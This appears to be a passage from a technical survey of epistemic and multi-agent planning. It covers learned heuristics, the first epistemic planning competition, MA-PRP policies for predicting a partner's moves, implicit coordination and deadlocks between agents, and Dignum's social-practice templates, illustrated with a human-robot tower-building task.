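where $h(s)$ is the network's estimate and $d(s)$ is the number of actions taken so far. A state three actions from the start and an estimated four from the goal scores 7. Leaving out $d$ cut the number of solved problems from 75 to 49, because the search could follow a long series of states that all looked promising. In one case it returned a plan of 1,951 steps where six would have done. Even with $d$, the shortest plan isn't guaranteed, because the network may overestimate distances.

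### What the learned heuristic achieved

In the main test, each domain had its own network, trained on problems from that domain, and each search had a ten-minute limit. The table gives the results on new problems. The state counts are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values, and cover only problems that both methods solved.

| Domain | Solved, learned | Solved, breadth-first | States, learned | States, breadth-first |
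|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly Line | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 10 | 14 |
| Collaboration and Communication | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 65 | 610 |
| Coin in the Box | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 75 | 102 |
| Grapevine | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 157 | 448 |
| Selective Communication | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 49 | 114 |
| The same, with useless extra actions | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6,188 | 7,918 |
| All | 59 of 66 | 61 of 66 | 64 | 242 |

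The learned heuristic helped in Collaboration and Communication, where agents look for boxes in a row of rooms and tell each other what they find. On one problem it expanded 20 states in 1.2 seconds, compared with 1,601 in 22.5 seconds for breadth-first search. But its plans in this domain were often longer, in one case 13 steps instead of 5. Over all the domains it was no faster than breadth-first search, at 1.00 seconds against 0.92, because the program runs the network separately for each state.

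In Grapevine the learned heuristic made the search worse. Breadth-first search solved two of the problems, with plans of five and six steps, in 2.0 and 4.4 seconds, but the learned search had solved neither after ten minutes. The average number of states leaves out these failures, so the Grapevine row looks better than it should. Briglia and colleagues explain that few sequences of actions reach the goal in this domain, so a small error can send the search the wrong way, and that states that look alike may need quite different plans. For example, whether Ben heard Anna's first remark may change only a few nested beliefs, but it determines whether her later lie will mislead him about Cara. The training set also had only four Grapevine problems, none of which needed more than four steps, while seven of the twelve test problems needed at least five.

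The researchers also trained a single network, CC-GR, on problems from Collaboration and Communication and Grapevine, then tested it on 59 problems from five domains. CC-GR and breadth-first search each solved 55, but CC-GR expanded 288 states compared with 389 for breadth-first search. The researchers take this as evidence that the network generalises to new domains, but their appendix suggests it learned very little. In Selective Communication, which was not in its training data, CC-GR expanded more states than breadth-first search in 14 of the 19 problems it solved. Its plans were the same length as those of breadth-first search in all 55 problems.

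The appendix also gives results for a network that used the order-of-appearance encoding and different training problems. In all 44 problems that both networks solved, they expanded the same number of states, including one where each expanded 35,063. This would be very unlikely if the estimates were guiding the search. Unless the tables contain an error, both networks probably gave almost every state the same estimate. In that case $f$ depends only on $d$, and the search is effectively breadth-first, with a different order within each level. This doesn't apply to the specialised network for Collaboration and Communication, whose counts and plan lengths are quite different.

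Briglia and colleagues compared the CC-GR network with H-EFP's heuristics on 75 problems, including some from a gossip domain. CC-GR solved 64, S_PG 62, SUB 58, L_PG 54 and C_PG 37. Breadth-first search solved the same 64 problems as CC-GR, according to the appendix, but the paper's main table omits it. On the 54 of these that S_PG also solved, S_PG typically expanded 7 states, CC-GR 86 and breadth-first search 97. S_PG was also the fastest, at 0.46 seconds against 2.4 for CC-GR and 1.0 for breadth-first search, even though it spent more time on each state. However, its plans can be longer, and one had 20 steps when 10 would have been enough.

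S_PG solved eight problems that breadth-first search did not, and breadth-first search solved ten that S_PG did not. Together they solved 72 of the 75. On these figures, a portfolio of S_PG and breadth-first search is a better default than a learned heuristic, unless the modeller has many similar problems to train on.

The researchers describe their system as a proof of concept and expect it to become faster once it can score states in batches. They calculate that batches of 32 would cut CC-GR's typical time from 4.1 seconds to about 1.1, slightly less than the 1.4 seconds for breadth-first search. This projection assumes that the extra time per state falls in exact proportion to batch size. Batching would not make the scores more accurate.

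### The first competition

Researchers who compare their planner with others usually choose the test problems themselves. The first International Epistemic Planning Competition, part of the ICAPS planning conference in Dublin in summer 2026, instead used problems that the entrants had not seen. Burigana (2026), in *Epistemic Planning Competition @IPC*, called for entries in February. Teams had until 30 April to finish their planners, after which the organisers accepted only bug fixes.

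Each planner received its problems in EPDDL, the common input language, or as a more explicit file produced by *plank*, the organisers' free toolkit. Plank checks an EPDDL description for errors and replaces general actions such as "any agent looks" with one action for each agent. It also includes a basic breadth-first planner that entrants could build on. Planners that don't use possible worlds could also enter if their developers translated the input.

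A planner had to return a fixed list of actions, or `null` if there was no solution. Plank's *validator* then checked whether the plan was correct. The organisers ranked planners first by correctness (the number of problems solved correctly), then by coverage (the number of problems the planner could handle) and finally by efficiency in time and memory. This order penalises a fast planner that returns wrong plans. Because plans had to be fixed lists, the competition did not test policies, which a robot needs if its partner can choose its own actions.

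DEPTH ("DEL Epistemic Planner with Tier Heuristics", where DEL is dynamic epistemic logic), a planner by Halim Djerroud, came second in the first International Epistemic Planning Competition, according to *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, an announcement from his laboratory, LISV. The announcement doesn't name the winner or the other entrants, or give any scores. Second place suggests that heuristic search is practical for planners based on DEL, but doesn't show how much DEPTH's heuristic contributed.

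### Choosing a planner

The choice of planner usually depends more on what the agents have to believe than on speed, because most of the fast planners cannot represent some kinds of belief.

| What the task needs | Planner that fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 or 2, false beliefs, no "or" | Compilation into literals (RP-MEP) | The number of facts grows steeply with depth and agents |
| Deeper nesting, with beliefs that come from what agents have seen | Perspective planner | It may guess wrongly what somebody else saw |
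| Beliefs with "or", such as "the robot knows whether it is red", and actions that some agents miss | Possible worlds (deep, DAEDALUS) | States grow, and correcting a false belief can leave an agent with no possible world |
| Knowledge with "or", where every action is public and nobody has false beliefs | Possible worlds compiled for a classical planner | It cannot represent private actions |
| Common belief as a goal | Possible worlds without a depth bound (EFP, deep), or perspectives extended to groups | Full states can become very large |

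DAEDALUS is missing from the last row because it simplifies states to a limited depth, and common belief has no last level.

The number of agents affects compilation-based planners the most. For planners that use possible worlds, what the agents are unsure about tends to matter more than how many agents there are, although EFP 2.0 could not handle eight agents in Grapevine. For tasks with many agents, no false beliefs and no disjunction, the perspective planner for knowledge is the one to try first.

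RP-MEP can easily handle the failed plan for cube 4, which involves two agents and a false belief about where a cube is. If the robot is the root agent, whose own beliefs make up the state, then "the human believes that the cube is at the left edge" has depth 1. If the human also watches the robot look under the cloth and has to conclude that the robot now knows the colour, the modeller needs possible worlds. That one look affects the choice of planner more than several purely physical steps would.

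### Signs of a wrong choice

A modeller can use plank's validator to check plans from any kind of planner, after describing the task in EPDDL. If a plan fails, the planner may have left out a belief containing "or", or guessed an unseen value incorrectly. The EPDDL description must follow the same rules as the planner's own description. For example, listeners in Grapevine keep their earlier opinions, so they must also do so in the EPDDL version. A plan that passes is correct only for the model, so the validator cannot detect a belief that the modeller left out of a precondition.

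Conversely, a planner may find no plan when one exists. To test for this, the modeller can give a small version of the task to plank's breadth-first planner. If the breadth-first planner finds a plan, the other planner probably failed because of its restrictions on depth or on the use of "or".

The number of states expanded helps to show why a search is slow. The Assembly Line problems differ only in how deeply the conditions of the actions nest beliefs. Breadth-first search expanded 14 states in every one it solved, but the time rose from 0.04 seconds to 66 seconds. A better heuristic could save very little time here, so the modeller should look for a faster representation of beliefs or a simpler model. In the hardest problem with useless extra actions that breadth-first search solved, it expanded 47,255 states at about 5 milliseconds each. The representation is fast enough there, but the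 search needs better guidance. If a heuristic search expands about as many states as breadth-first search on small problems, the heuristic isn't guiding it. The two searches are best compared problem by problem, since an average over the problems that both solved leaves out the failures.

A timeout does not mean that no plan exists. If the time ran out during compilation, the task probably has too many agents or too much nesting for that method. If it ran out during the search, another heuristic is worth trying before another kind of planner. Breadth-first search and CC-GR failed to solve two of the Grapevine problems within ten minutes, but S_PG solved them in 10 and 13 seconds.

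## Planning for what other agents intend and will do

After the robot tells the human that cube 4 is behind the tower, the human can fetch it, but may also steady the pile, reach for the triangle or wait. Knowing what a partner believes rules out some moves but doesn't determine which of the others the partner will choose. To plan for that choice, a robot needs either a policy that works whatever the partner does or some idea of what the partner is trying to achieve.

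### A policy for one agent

Muise, Felli and colleagues, in *Planning for a Single Agent in a Multi-Agent Environment Using FOND* (2016), start from the first option, and have a FOND planner treat the other agents' moves as possible outcomes of the robot's own actions. This is *first-person multi-agent planning*, because the plan belongs to one agent that can't give the others orders. Miller, Pearce and Sonenberg, in *Social Planning for Trusted Autonomy* (2018), define such a problem as

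$$\langle Ag, F, I, (G_i)_{i\in Ag}, (A_i)_{i\in Ag}\rangle.$$

The set of agents is $Ag$, and the planning agent is agent 0. $F$ is the set of facts, and $I$ contains those that hold at the start. Each agent $i$ has a goal $G_i$ and a set of actions $A_i$, which usually includes doing nothing. The solution is a policy $P: 2^F \to A_0$ for agent 0 only. The facts may be restricted modal literals, so a program can first compile nested beliefs into ordinary facts and then plan for the other agents' moves.

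The planner for these problems is MA-PRP, a modified version of the FOND planner PRP. Muise, Felli and colleagues (2015), in *Leveraging FOND Planning Technology to Solve Multi-Agent Planning Problems*, describe how it works. It assumes that everybody can see the whole state, that the agents act in a fixed order, and that the planner knows everyone's goals and possible actions. It then builds the policy in rounds:

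1. It finds an ordinary plan as if the robot controlled everybody, with the human making whatever moves are convenient. The robot's steps become the first rules of the policy.
2. For each state the policy can reach, it lists every move the human could make there and the states that would follow.
3. If one of those states has no rule yet, it plans again from that state.
4. If no plan exists from a state, it forbids the robot's earlier action that allowed the human to bring that state about.
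5. It repeats this until the policy stops changing.

MA-PRP works out the human partner's available moves during the search. The researchers first considered leaving PRP unchanged and writing these moves into the problem description. But the moves depend on the state, since a human can't hand over a cube that they aren't holding. Every robot action would have needed a separate set of outcomes for each situation the human might be in.

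### Two turns at the tower

Suppose cube 1 is in place as the base. Cubes 2 and 4 are in front of the human, cube 3 is in front of the robot, and the triangle is between the human and the robot. Each agent can hold one object at a time, and supporting the pile requires a free hand. The robot waits two turns to let the human place cube 2.

With empty hands, the human has six options: take cube 2, take cube 4, take the triangle, take cube 1 off the pile, support the pile, or do nothing. After picking something up, the human can put it on the pile, hand it to the robot or do nothing. After supporting the pile or doing nothing, the human has the same six options as before. Two turns therefore allow

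$$4\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 6 = 24$$

sequences of human moves. They end in only 12 different situations, because several sequences come to the same thing, but a complete policy needs to cover all 12.

Now assume that the human wants to finish the tower in the right order. Eight steps remain, two for each of four objects. Taking cube 2 leaves seven. Supporting the pile or doing nothing leaves eight, and the other moves leave more, because the human then has to get rid of the wrong object first. On the second turn, putting cube 2 on the pile is again the only move that reduces the number of steps left. A planner that keeps only the best move on each turn has one sequence to consider instead of 24. If it keeps the best two and breaks ties in favour of doing nothing, it has four.

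MA-PRP makes the same reduction with a heuristic. It estimates how close each of the partner's moves would bring the partner to the assumed goal, and keeps the best $k$. With $n$ partners, each robot action then has about $k^n$ outcomes, so a second human with six options would raise the number of outcomes in the first turn from six to about 36. Dropping the other moves leaves gaps in the policy. If the human picks up cube 4 first, perhaps just to have it ready, a policy built on the best one or two moves doesn't specify what the robot should do.

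### What an assumed goal is worth

Muise, Felli and colleagues tested this on Tic-Tac-Toe, Blocksworld and their version of Sokoban. In Blocksworld, two agents rearrange blocks towards the same goal, while in Sokoban, two agents try to push one box to different places. They ran each policy 1,000 times against simulated agents, which chose their moves by playing out possible continuations. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, by how many of the other agent's moves the planner considered.

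| Problem | Best 1 | Best 2 | Best 3 | Best 4 | All | 3 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, mean of ten problems | 20 | 49 | 82 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe, playing for a draw (two problems) | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–4 | 3–16 | 100 | 39–81 |
| Sokoban, fourth problem | 67 | 98 | 97 | 99 | Out of memory | 37 |
| Sokoban, fifth problem | 28 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

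Assuming goals for other agents works well in Sokoban. The planner ran out of memory on four of the five problems when it considered every move, but considering only the two or three best moves was enough for success rates of 96% or more. Much of the difficulty came from moves that only get in the way, such as pushing the box to a spot useless to both agents.

In Blocksworld, the only cooperative domain and so the closest to the tower, the assumption didn't help. Considering all the moves took less than half a second on every problem and was at least as successful on average as considering only the best four. It was also faster, presumably because scoring the moves took more time than it saved. Considering three random moves worked much better than considering the best three, though it usually led to larger policies. These problems are small, and a larger cooperative task might well require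 limiting the moves considered. The 2016 paper reports that modelling other agents' goals improves the quality of the solutions, but in the 2015 results, whether it does depends heavily on the domain.

A wrong prediction about another agent's actions can be worse than no prediction, even when the planner is right about the agent's goal. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the planner correctly assumed that the opponent wanted to win, but the heuristic was a poor guide to which moves the opponent would make. Policies that prepared for the four moves that the heuristic ranked best succeeded in at most 16% of games, far less often than policies that prepared for three random moves.

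Miller, Pearce and Sonenberg describe a more cautious search, which deals with the partner's most plausible moves first, then less plausible ones as time and memory allow. A bad ranking wastes time, but it leaves moves unaddressed only if the planner has to stop early. They also give an example of partners who share a goal and still surprise each other. A robot applies sealant to holes in a panel, and a human puts a fastener in each hole and tightens it. Some people place all the fasteners before tightening any, while others finish one hole at a time. People who work either way want a finished panel, so the robot can't tell from the goal alone which hole to prepare next.

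### Waiting as a random outcome

Two of the Blocksworld problems had success rates of only 68% and 85% even when the planner considered every move. In many of the failed runs both agents did nothing, each expecting the other to start.

FOND planners usually assume *fairness*, which means that if an action is repeated forever, each of its possible outcomes eventually occurs. That is reasonable for a gripper that sometimes drops a block. If the planner also treats a human partner as a source of chance, fairness implies that the human will act if the robot waits long enough, so a policy of waiting counts as a solution. But a human who is waiting for the robot isn't choosing at random and may keep waiting. Muise, Felli and colleagues acknowledge that agents are not always fair and conclude that models with several agents need some way to break deadlocks.

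### Steps that make sense to the partner

A robot can use the fact that a partner who shares its goal is also planning. In *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017) study agents who have a joint goal but no agreed plan. Each agent plans everyone's actions, but includes another agent's action only if that agent will be able to tell, when the time comes, that the action is possible and leads to the goal.

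In one example, Anne is going on holiday and wants Bob to be able to use her apartment. She could put the key under the doormat and count on Bob to take it. This plan is valid in classical planning because the key will be there. But Bob doesn't know about the key, so from his point of view looking under the mat may well achieve nothing, and Anne can't expect him to do it. If she also phones him to say where the key is, he can work out for himself that he should take it and open the door with it.

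Formally, let $\omega(a)$ be the agent who performs action $a$, let $K_i$ stand for "agent $i$ knows", and let $((a))\varphi$ mean that $a$ is possible and that $\varphi$ will hold afterwards. For a sequence of $n$ actions, we build a formula backwards from the goal $\gamma$, adding one action at a time:

$$\Phi_n = \gamma, \qquad \Phi_{k-1} = K_{\omega(a_k)}((a_k))\,\Phi_k.$$

Each line requires the agent whose turn it is to know that the step is possible and that the rest of the plan will then work. The sequence is an *implicitly coordinated plan* if the initial state satisfies $\Phi_0$. In the example of the key under the mat, $\Phi_0$ is $K_{Anne}((announce))\,K_{Bob}((take))\,h$, where $h$ means that Bob has the key. Without the phone call, the formula $K_{Bob}((take))\,h$ is false.

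The planner can evaluate the nested formula one step at a time. Before each step it performs a *perspective shift*, replacing the designated worlds with all those that the acting agent considers possible, and checks that the step works in every one of them. The agents also don't all have to understand the plan from the start. Suppose agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can only pass it to agent 2, and only agent 1 knows the address. Agent 2 can't tell at first that passing the letter on will be right, but can read the envelope on receiving it. Agent 1 can foresee this, so the plan counts as implicitly coordinated for agent 1.

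An agent can also give another agent information it needs without being asked. In *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, a father phones an employee and says he wants a birthday present waiting at a post office. An employee who adopts this goal can plan to tell him which post office has the present, although he never asked.

Engesser and colleagues' planner took 5 seconds on average to solve letter-passing problems with 50 agents. It took 39 seconds for 30 agents in a harder version, where whoever holds the letter can check only whether it is for them. These times are low because there is one possible world for each possible addressee, and no action adds more. The planner took about two hours on a card puzzle in which two players have to tell each other their hands in public without revealing any card to a third. The first player had 46,376 possible announcements.

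The definition uses knowledge in the strict sense, so agents can lack information but can't hold false beliefs. It covers Bob, who doesn't know where the key is, but not the human who wrongly expects cube 4 to be at the left edge of the table.

### Lazy and eager agents

Agents can fail as a group even if each has a sound plan, because their plans may differ. Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2018) investigated which agents' preferences make this more or less likely in *Better Eager Than Lazy?*. They assume that each agent has a policy that would certainly succeed if everybody followed it and that also covers any solvable situation the others might bring about.

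A *lazy* agent prefers plans in which somebody else acts. If only the triangle is left to place, and the robot and the human are both lazy and can both reach it, each will plan for the other to place it, so neither moves. This is the *deadlock* seen in the Blocksworld runs.

A *naively eager* agent acts whenever some successful plan allows it to. Such agents never deadlock, but they can undo each other's work indefinitely. For example, a chess piece starts in the middle of a row of five cells, and the goal is for it to reach either end. Agent 1 can only move it left, and agent 2 can only move it right. If agent 1 moves it to cell 2, agent 2 may move it back to cell 3, and this may go on forever. Roboticists call constant activity without progress a *livelock* (*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, 2025).

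The remedy is for agents to be *optimally eager*, which means that each agent chooses a plan with the fewest remaining steps and acts itself if there is a tie. Once the piece is in cell 2, it is one step from the left end and three from the right, so agent 2 leaves it alone.

Counting steps takes care when the agents have different information. Suppose the piece is in cell 3, but agent 1 thinks it may be in cell 4 and agent 2 thinks it may be in cell 2. Agent 1 expects at worst two steps to the right end and three to the left, so it wants agent 2 to act. Agent 2 expects at worst three steps to the right and two to the left, so it wants agent 1 to act, and they deadlock. Bolander and colleagues therefore have every agent count the steps of a plan from the viewpoint of whoever would carry them out. Both directions then take three steps, and each agent is willing to start.

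With this measure, they prove that optimally eager agents always reach the goal if they all have the same information, but that no preference guarantees this if their information differs. In the counterexample, the piece has to end up on a target cell, but agent 1 knows only that the left end is a target and agent 2 knows only that the right end is. Each agent's only sensible move is to push toward the end it knows about, so the piece goes back and forth. Any group of two or more agents can fail in this way on some solvable task.

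Communication can solve the problem in some cases. In another of the researchers' examples, two robots have to pass each other in a cramped space, and each knows only its own destination. They succeed if the first to arrive can announce it, for instance by visibly powering down, but they need seven moves, whereas five would be enough if both robots knew both destinations. The researchers also suggest that agents could learn from each other's moves. If agent 1 pushes the piece left, agent 2 might infer that there is a target on the left. Their 2018 agents can't make this inference because they consider only the present state and not how it came about.

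These results assume that actions are instantaneous and happen one at a time. In the model, two optimally eager agents would have no trouble with the triangle, since whichever acts first takes it and the other then leaves it alone. At a real table, both agents might reach for it at the same time.

*DPBench* (2026) tests agents that do act at the same moment, using language models that compete for shared resources. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 90% of runs ended in deadlock. Instructions that broke the symmetry between the agents, or fixed the order in which to take resources, reduced the deadlock rate to about zero. Three rounds of messages before acting had the same effect, but a single round made no measurable difference. Agents can announce their intentions in one round, but they also need to react to each other's announcements. Gemini 2.5 Flash is no longer a leading model, so the 90%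 rate may not hold for newer ones.

A system can also look for deadlocks while the agents work. *SyncPlan* (2026) keeps a graph of which agent is waiting for which. Before it records that agent $i$ is waiting for agent $j$, it checks whether $j$ is already waiting for $i$, directly or through others. This works for software agents that declare their waits, but not for a human who politely holds back without saying so. The method also isn't designed to catch a livelock, in which no agent is waiting.

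### When the policy becomes too large

Engesser and Miller (2020), in *Implicit Coordination Using FOND Planning*, combined the two approaches. They split each action into a choice and an execution. When an agent chooses an action, the actual world may non-deterministically become any world that the agent considers possible. A FOND policy has to succeed for every outcome, so it has to succeed from that agent's point of view. Their translation to FOND planning covers problems in which no action increases the number of possible worlds. For these problems, finding an implicitly coordinated policy is EXPTIME-complete, as in ordinary FOND planning, so an algorithm can always decide whether one exists.

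Being decidable doesn't make it quick. They tested the method on robots in a corridor that know only their own destinations, and allowed up to a day for each problem. Small problems with two robots were manageable, but those with three or four took much longer. A good heuristic helped, and solved the largest problem after a planner based on possible worlds had run out of its 32 GB of memory. An earlier algorithm for this task has a running time of up to about

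$$n^{a^2+a}$$

for $a$ robots and $n$ positions. With ten positions, this bound is a million for two robots, $10^{12}$ for three and $10^{20}$ for four.

MA-PRP has the same problem for a different reason. On the fifth Sokoban problem, its policy grew from 906 rules to more than 10,000 when MA-PRP considered three of the opponent's moves instead of one. At the tower, two turns gave 24 sequences, and at that rate ten turns would give about 8 million. Merging identical situations reduces this a good deal, but tracking beliefs leaves fewer situations to merge, since two tables that look the same count as different if the human saw only one of them being arranged.

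If the robot assumes a goal for the human, it prunes these branches only in its own model, and the human may have made a different assumption about the robot. A rule that both of them know limits what each has to expect from the other. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (2026) formalises this for agents that plan separately on a shared system. Without coordination, they may fail to reach their goals even if each agent's policy is correct by itself. The paper proposes a set of *conventions*, which are rules for choosing a policy. If every agent follows them, the combined behaviour achieves all the goals without communication while the agents plan or act.

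Some evidence suggests that shared structure also helps when agents work with people. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents Through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) proposes that artificial agents adapt poorly to new teammates because they don't divide a task into the same parts as their partners. Agents trained with a shared division did significantly better than earlier agents in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, both with unfamiliar artificial partners and with humans. In the tower task, the equivalent would be for the human and the robot to both see the task as a series of turns, with one cube placed per turn, and to both know who places the triangle. The robot could then rule out most of the 24 sequences without guessing what the human wants, and the human would know when to wait for the robot.

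## Writing a shared interaction as a template

The rule "We take turns, and the human puts on the triangle" excludes most of the 24 sequences at the tower, but to plan with it, a robot also has to know when the task has begun, what shows that a turn is over, and what it may do during its own turn. Frank Dignum and colleagues write this down in a format taken from *social practice theory*, a theory in sociology that explains much of everyday life through shared routines such as cooking or commuting. The encyclopedia entry *Practice Theories* (2019) describes a practice as routine behaviour that connects know-how, objects, understandings and emotions.

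Reckwitz, in *Toward a Theory of Social Practices* (2002), contrasts practice theory with accounts that place social life mainly in people's minds, in texts or in interactions between people. Dignum (2022), in *Social Practices*, takes three components of a practice from Reckwitz and the sociologist Elizabeth Shove. When a family takes the children to school, the *material* includes the car, the route and the school bags. The *competence* is the knowledge and skills people need, such as driving. The *meaning* is how they understand what happens. For example, letting the oldest child sit in front marks that child's position in the family. Some sociologists also count solitary routines, such as doing the laundry, as practices. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, exclude these and require direct interaction between people.

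### The fields

The three components are too loose for a program to use. Dignum and Dignum (2015), in *Contextualized planning using social practices*, sketched a version for software agents, with an example from emergency management. The template in the 2022 paper has sixteen fields in four groups. The paper fills them in for the school run, in which Fred and Madeleine are the parents and Carlos and Claire are the children.

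| Group | Field | School run |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Roles | Father, mother, child, neighbour, neighbour's child |
| | Actors | Fred, Madeleine, Carlos, Claire |
| | Resources | Fred's, Madeleine's and the neighbours' cars, bikes, coats, school bags |
| | Affordances | Something that can carry five people; something that can carry bags |
| | Places | Home, school, the route between them |
| | Time | 8:00–8:30 |
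| Meaning | Purpose | The children are at school before 9:00 |
| | Promoted values | Driving promotes self-enhancement; cycling promotes self-transcendence |
| | Counts-as rules | Arriving on time counts as showing respect to the teacher |
| Expectations | Plan pattern | Get ready; then drive, park and let the children out, or send them with the neighbours |
| | Norms | Everyone wears a seatbelt; the parent obeys the traffic rules |
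| | Strategies | The parent checks the seatbelts; the children sit in the back, except the oldest |
| | Start condition | Breakfast is finished, or it is 8:30 |
| | End condition | The children are at school, or the time is up |
| Activities | Possible actions | Drive, cycle, sing, fasten a seatbelt |
| | Requirements | The parent can drive and knows the way; the children can get from the car park into school |

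An *affordance* is what an object or setting allows people to do. The template requires something that can carry five people, not Fred's car in particular, so Madeleine's car will do if Fred's doesn't start. A *counts-as rule* gives an action a social meaning that depends on the context and the role. *Interactions as Social Practices* (Dignum, 2018) gives the example of a lecture, where a raised hand means "I have a question" if a student raises it and "the lecture is starting" if the lecturer does.

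Dignum distinguishes strategies from norms using Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom's grammar of rules. A *strategy* is an expectation about who does what under which condition. A *norm* adds that the person must, may or must not do it, and can add a penalty. In the school run, "children sit in the back" is a strategy, so a child who climbs into the front surprises the others but breaks no rule.

The same practice has to cover many mornings, so Dignum also specifies which fields may vary between them. The roles, plan pattern, norms, strategies and requirements stay the same. The purposes, values and counts-as rules can vary as long as all the mornings share a common core of them. The general start condition is met whenever the start condition for any one morning is met.

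### Landmarks with gaps between them

The formal version combines a logic of actions with the logic of belief from the earlier sections. It needs only a few expressions:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $[a:\alpha]\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is certain to hold after $a$ does $\alpha$ |
| $\langle a:\alpha\rangle\varphi$ | $\varphi$ may hold after $a$ does $\alpha$ |
| $DO(a:\alpha)$, $DONE(a:\alpha)$ | $a$ does $\alpha$ next; $a$ has just done $\alpha$ |
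| $Goal_a\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is a goal of $a$ |
| $CB_A\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is common belief in the group $A$ |
| $\alpha;\beta$ and $\alpha+\beta$ and $\alpha\,\&\,\beta$ | One after the other; one or the other; both at once |

A group can replace $a$. "Fred drives" does not specify what anyone else does at the same time, so Madeleine can leave for work without contradicting it.

Gaps enter through *abstract actions*. If $\varphi$ is a condition, $\alpha\varphi$ stands for a choice among all the actions that would achieve $\varphi$ from the present state. A plan pattern is built from abstract actions, each with its own landmark. For the school run it is

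$$\gamma\varphi = \gamma_1\varphi_1;\ \big((\gamma_2\varphi_2;\ \gamma_3\varphi_3;\ \gamma_4\varphi_4) + \gamma_5\varphi_5\big).$$

| Stage | Activity | Landmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the children and their bags | The children are ready with their bags |
| 2 | Everyone gets in the car; drive | The car is at school |
| 3 | Park | The car is in a safe place |
| 4 | The children get out and go in | The children are at school |
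| 5 (instead of 2–4) | The children go to the neighbours, who drive them | The children are at school |

The pattern doesn't specify who finds Claire's missing shoe in stage 1 or which streets Fred takes in stage 2. Fred plans the route himself, perhaps around roadworks.

Each landmark is also a *purpose*, which means that everybody knows why people are working towards it. Leaving out a clause about overlapping contexts, action $\alpha$ by participant $a$ has purpose $\varphi$ if

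$$CB_A\big(DO(a:\alpha) \to Goal_a\,\varphi \land B_a[a:\alpha]\varphi\big).$$

When Fred drives off, it is common belief that he wants the car to be at school and expects driving to get it there. The template supplies the partner's goal, which MA-PRP's users had to assume. This definition is strong because it attributes a purpose to every participant, including a child who gets into the car only because a parent said so.

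Dignum leaves the number of landmarks to the modeller. More landmarks make the interaction more predictable but leave the participants less freedom. Their wording matters just as much. In the example, bikes are among the resources, and Dignum writes that it makes no difference whether the children go by car or by bike. But the landmarks of stages 2 and 3 are about the car, so a family that cycles reaches neither. "The children are at the school gate" would have covered both ways of travelling.

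A modeller might therefore begin with the purpose of the interaction and work backwards to the few conditions that every acceptable version passes through. The next step might be to find the points where one person has to wait for another, since each of these points needs a strategy for who moves. The roles and affordances follow from the actions, and the norms and counts-as rules can come last.

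### Three checks on a finished practice

Dignum defines three properties that a useful practice should have but that the format doesn't guarantee. A practice is *feasible* if at least one way of following its plan pattern from start to end consists of actions that some participant is able to perform. Being able requires more than skill:

$$G_a\,\alpha = Cap(a,\alpha) \land \langle a:\alpha\rangle\top.$$

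Fred must know how to drive ($Cap$), and driving must be possible in the situation ($\langle a:\alpha\rangle\top$), which requires a working car. The modeller has to check this at each step, since Fred cannot park at the school while the car is still at home.

A practice is *normative* if it is feasible and the participants can complete it without breaking any norm that applies along the way. Suppose one seatbelt is broken and the family needs every seat. The drive is still feasible, but someone would have to travel without a seatbelt, so only the neighbours can keep the practice normative.

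A practice is *complete* if it is feasible and its actions produce every social result in its plan pattern, either directly or through a counts-as rule. If one landmark of a meeting is that the members have accepted last week's minutes, some visible action has to count as accepting them, perhaps silence after the chair asks for objections. The school run passes this check trivially because all its landmarks are physical, so its rule about respect for the teacher isn't needed.

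Feasibility guarantees much less than a policy does. MA-PRP looked for rules that work whatever the partner does, whereas a feasible practice needs only one route that works if everyone cooperates. The example shows how little spare time such a route can have. One of Dignum's tables gives the school run 20 minutes and the other gives it 30. If breakfast lasts until 8:30, a 20-minute run is in time, but a 30-minute run ends at 9:00, which is too late because the purpose requires the children to be there *before* 9:00.

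### How a practice supplies common belief

Suppose Fred has just parked, and the children should now get out. In Dignum's logic, with $A$ for the participants and $C$ for the children, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The school run is active. By an axiom, $active(sp) \to CB_A(active(sp))$, so it is common belief that it is active.
2. The plan pattern puts "the children get out" directly after "park". By definition, this creates a strategy whose condition $\psi$ is that Fred has parked: $$CB_A(CB_C\,\psi) \land CB_A(active(sp)) \to CB_A(DO(C:\gamma_4\varphi_4)).$$
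3. Everybody is in the car and notices it stop in the car park, so everybody commonly believes that the children commonly believe $\psi$.
4. It follows that everybody commonly believes that the children will get out next.

The practice spares Fred from having to consider what each child might do, what each thinks he is waiting for, and whether to say something. He needs to know only that the school run is on and which landmark they have all seen, so he never has to compute the levels of nested belief. The 2018 paper calls a practice *useful* only if, among other things, a strategy covers every point where one actor takes over from another, so that nobody has to arrange the hand-over explicitly.

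Strategies establish less common belief when the interaction reaches a choice. After stage 1, they establish only that the family will either drive or go to the neighbours. Fred still has to say which, or pick up the car keys where the children can see.

The first step matters most, and it is an assumption. On the first day of the holidays, for example, Fred might forget the date and go to look for the school bags at 8:30 while the children go back to bed. The start condition is met, so the axiom implies that everybody believes the school run is on, but the children don't believe it. The logic cannot describe this situation, although a robot would need to reason about beliefs in situations like this.

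The third step needs an observation that the template doesn't provide. Dignum writes that the participants in a complete practice share a common belief about the physical state throughout, because they share the plan pattern. That claims too much, since they know from the pattern what follows a landmark, but not whether somebody has reached it. If the children get their bags ready upstairs while Fred is outside scraping ice off the windscreen, stage 1 is over and he doesn't know it. The modeller also has to choose the right group $A$. Madeleine is among the listed actors, but if she has already gone to work, she can't see the car stop, so step 3 fails unless she is left out.

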